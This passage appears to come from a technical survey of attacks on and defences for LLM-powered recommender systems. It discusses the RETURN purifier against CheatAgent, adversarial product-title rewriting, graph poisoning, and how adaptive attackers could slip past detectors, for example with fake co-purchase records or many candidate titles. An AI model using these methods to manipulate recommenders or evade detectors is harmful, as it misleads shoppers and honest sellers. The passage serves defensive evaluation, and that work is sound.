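Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, introduced RETURN, which repairs a shopper's purchase history before the recommender receives it. It defends against CheatAgent, an attack that uses a language model to pick products that will mislead the recommender and inserts up to three of them into the history after the recommender has been trained. CheatAgent aims to make recommendations worse rather than to promote a product. The researchers compare the attack to clickbait, where an enticing listing attracts clicks from shoppers who don't want the product.

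RETURN looks for products that don't belong with the others. It counts how often other shoppers bought each pair of products the same number of places apart, and gives product $i$ in the history the score

$$A_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\text{times } i \text{ and } j \text{ occurred } |i-j| \text{ places apart}}{\text{times } i \text{ and any product occurred } |i-j| \text{ places apart}}$$

Suppose a history contains a chef's knife, a tent and a cutting board. If nobody else bought the tent at these distances from the knife or the board, its score is zero and RETURN deletes it. If a product has a low score above zero, RETURN replaces it with one that better fits the rest of the history. Because the number of inserted products is unknown, RETURN repeats the repair ten times with varying numbers of suspected products and combines the ten resulting recommendations by vote.

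The tests used films, music and the Chinese shopping site Taobao, but no Amazon data. In the MovieLens test on P5, which represented each film by a number, these were the shares of users whose real next film was in the top ten:

| Histories | Without RETURN | With RETURN |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30.55% | 24.98% |
| Altered by CheatAgent | 11.71% | 20.91% |

RETURN gains 9.2 points under attack and loses 5.6 without one, so it improves performance overall only if more than about 38% of histories are under attack. With a different way of numbering the films, the loss fell to 1.3 points and the threshold to about 16%. The 5.6-point loss doesn't support the researchers' claim that RETURN almost maintains performance for unaffected users. On Taobao, the published figures for unaltered histories exactly match those of a reduced version of RETURN under attack in another table, so they are probably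 a copying error.

Part of the benefit came from simply removing suspicious products. On the same MovieLens test, deleting the three products with the highest perplexity gave 19.35%, close to RETURN's 20.91%. On Taobao, deletion helped little, giving 11.53% compared with 13.84% for RETURN and 10.99% with no defence.

RETURN leaves product text alone, so it would not stop a seller who rewrites the garlic press's title.

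#### Removing suspicious links

Graph repair uses a similar idea. A link between a garlic press and a tent looks suspicious because their texts differ, so the repair removes it or gives it less weight. Suppose a classifier drops every link between products whose vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.5, then averages what remains. The table applies this rule to two attacks on the garlic press from earlier sections.

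| Attack | Average without repair | Average with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the cutting board and chopping bowl replaced by links to two tents | (0.425, 0.575) Camping | (0.75, 0.25) Kitchen |
| Press's own text rewritten as camping gear | (0.55, 0.45) Kitchen | (0.35, 0.65) Camping |

In the first case, the rule removes the two tents, and the classifier puts the press back in Kitchen. In the second, the rule removes the genuine links that had protected the press. GNNGuard had the same weakness against rewritten text.

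Ma and colleagues also propose purifying the graph to defend against their poisoning attacks. The hardest test for any such method is their combined attack, which alters text and links together. *ZeroGAR* tested existing graph defences on zero-shot models and found that they did not consistently improve robustness. Some lowered accuracy on unaltered graphs or even under attack. A shop without local labels would also find it hard to choose a setting such as the 0.5 threshold, since it can't check which value keeps honest products in the right category.

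### Limiting queries and edits

Search programs need many attempts, so a shop can slow them down by making each attempt take longer, for example by recomputing product embeddings only once a week. TextFooler used an average of 104 queries per Beauty title on RecFormer, which would take two years at one query a week. DeepWordBug needed about 27 against TALLRec, which would take half a year. A program that starts by removing each word in turn would spend ten weeks on a ten-word title before trying any replacements.

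Attackers can get around a limit on title changes. A seller with twenty similar garlic presses could try a different title on each one every week. An attacker with a good surrogate model could search for an effective title offline and submit only the final one. The limit therefore protects best against attackers who know little about the system.

Limiting how often the recommender takes in edited text delays honest sellers' corrections. The shop can reduce this harm by showing the new text to shoppers at once and delaying only the recommender's copy. None of these studies measures the effect of such a limit, but a tester could rerun the search programs with limits of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 queries and report the exposure gained at each. Measuring the harm to honest sellers would require a record of real sellers' edits, which the public Amazon data lack.

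### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attack designed for an undefended system can fail by chance against a defended one. Suppose a search program finds 50 titles that raise the garlic press's exposure, and the correction step undoes 45 of them. If the program submits only its best title, the defence will probably stop it. An attacker who knows about the correction can first run each candidate through a similar language model and submit one of the five that survive. Testing only the first attack would make the defence look 90% effective, even though the second could get past it.

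The same reasoning applies to detectors. GuardAgent misses 12% of manipulated titles on the Amazon data. If an attacker could produce ten effective titles, each with an independent 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes would be $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. Real titles for the same product aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but the attacker can raise it by learning which kinds of edits pass.

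| Defence | Attack in the test | Did the attack adapt to the defended system? |
|---|---|---|
| Title correction with GPT-3.5 | Titles optimised against the undefended RecFormer | No |
| P-Scanner | Triggers chosen in advance | No, although its training included a trigger generator that adapted to it |
| GuardAgent | Six attack programs and DrunkAgent | No |
| RETURN | CheatAgent, against the undefended recommender | No |
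| *TrustGLM*'s retraining on altered text | TextHoaxer | Apparently, because the program queries the model under attack |
| Graph defences in *ZeroGAR* | Attacks designed on a separate GCN | Apparently not |

*TrustGLM*'s text test comes closest to the right design. *TrustGLM* reports evaluating the retrained models in the same way as the original ones, so TextHoaxer searched for words that fooled the retrained models. That may be one reason the recovery was only partial.

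An attacker can adapt to RETURN with little effort. RETURN divides a product's score by the number of that product's own purchase records, so a product with few records is easy to disguise. Suppose the tent has five records at a given distance from other products, none involving a chef's knife. If fake accounts add 20 records that pair it with the knife, the tent's score rises from 0 to 20/25, or 0.8, and RETURN would treat the two as products normally bought together. RETURN still worked when the researchers added random noise to the purchase data, but random noise, unlike these fake records, doesn't favour any particular pair.

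A shop could fairly object to giving a simulated seller a full copy of its detector, since real sellers won't know its defences, just as they don't know its prompt. But sellers can learn something from each rejected title, and those who suspect a language-model detector can practise on a public one. A tester can therefore run two versions of the test. In the first, the attacker knows what kind of defence the shop uses, sees only whether it accepts each title, and has a realistic limit on attempts. In the second, the attacker has the defence itself, which measures the shop's worst case.

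In both versions, the search program should score each candidate by the output of the whole system, including the correction step or detector. The tester should fix the detector's false-flag rate beforehand, because otherwise the shop could appear to resist the attack by flagging more honest listings. The tester should also keep the original attacks in the test. If the informed attacker does worse than the uninformed one, the search has failed, and its result is little evidence of how well the defence works.
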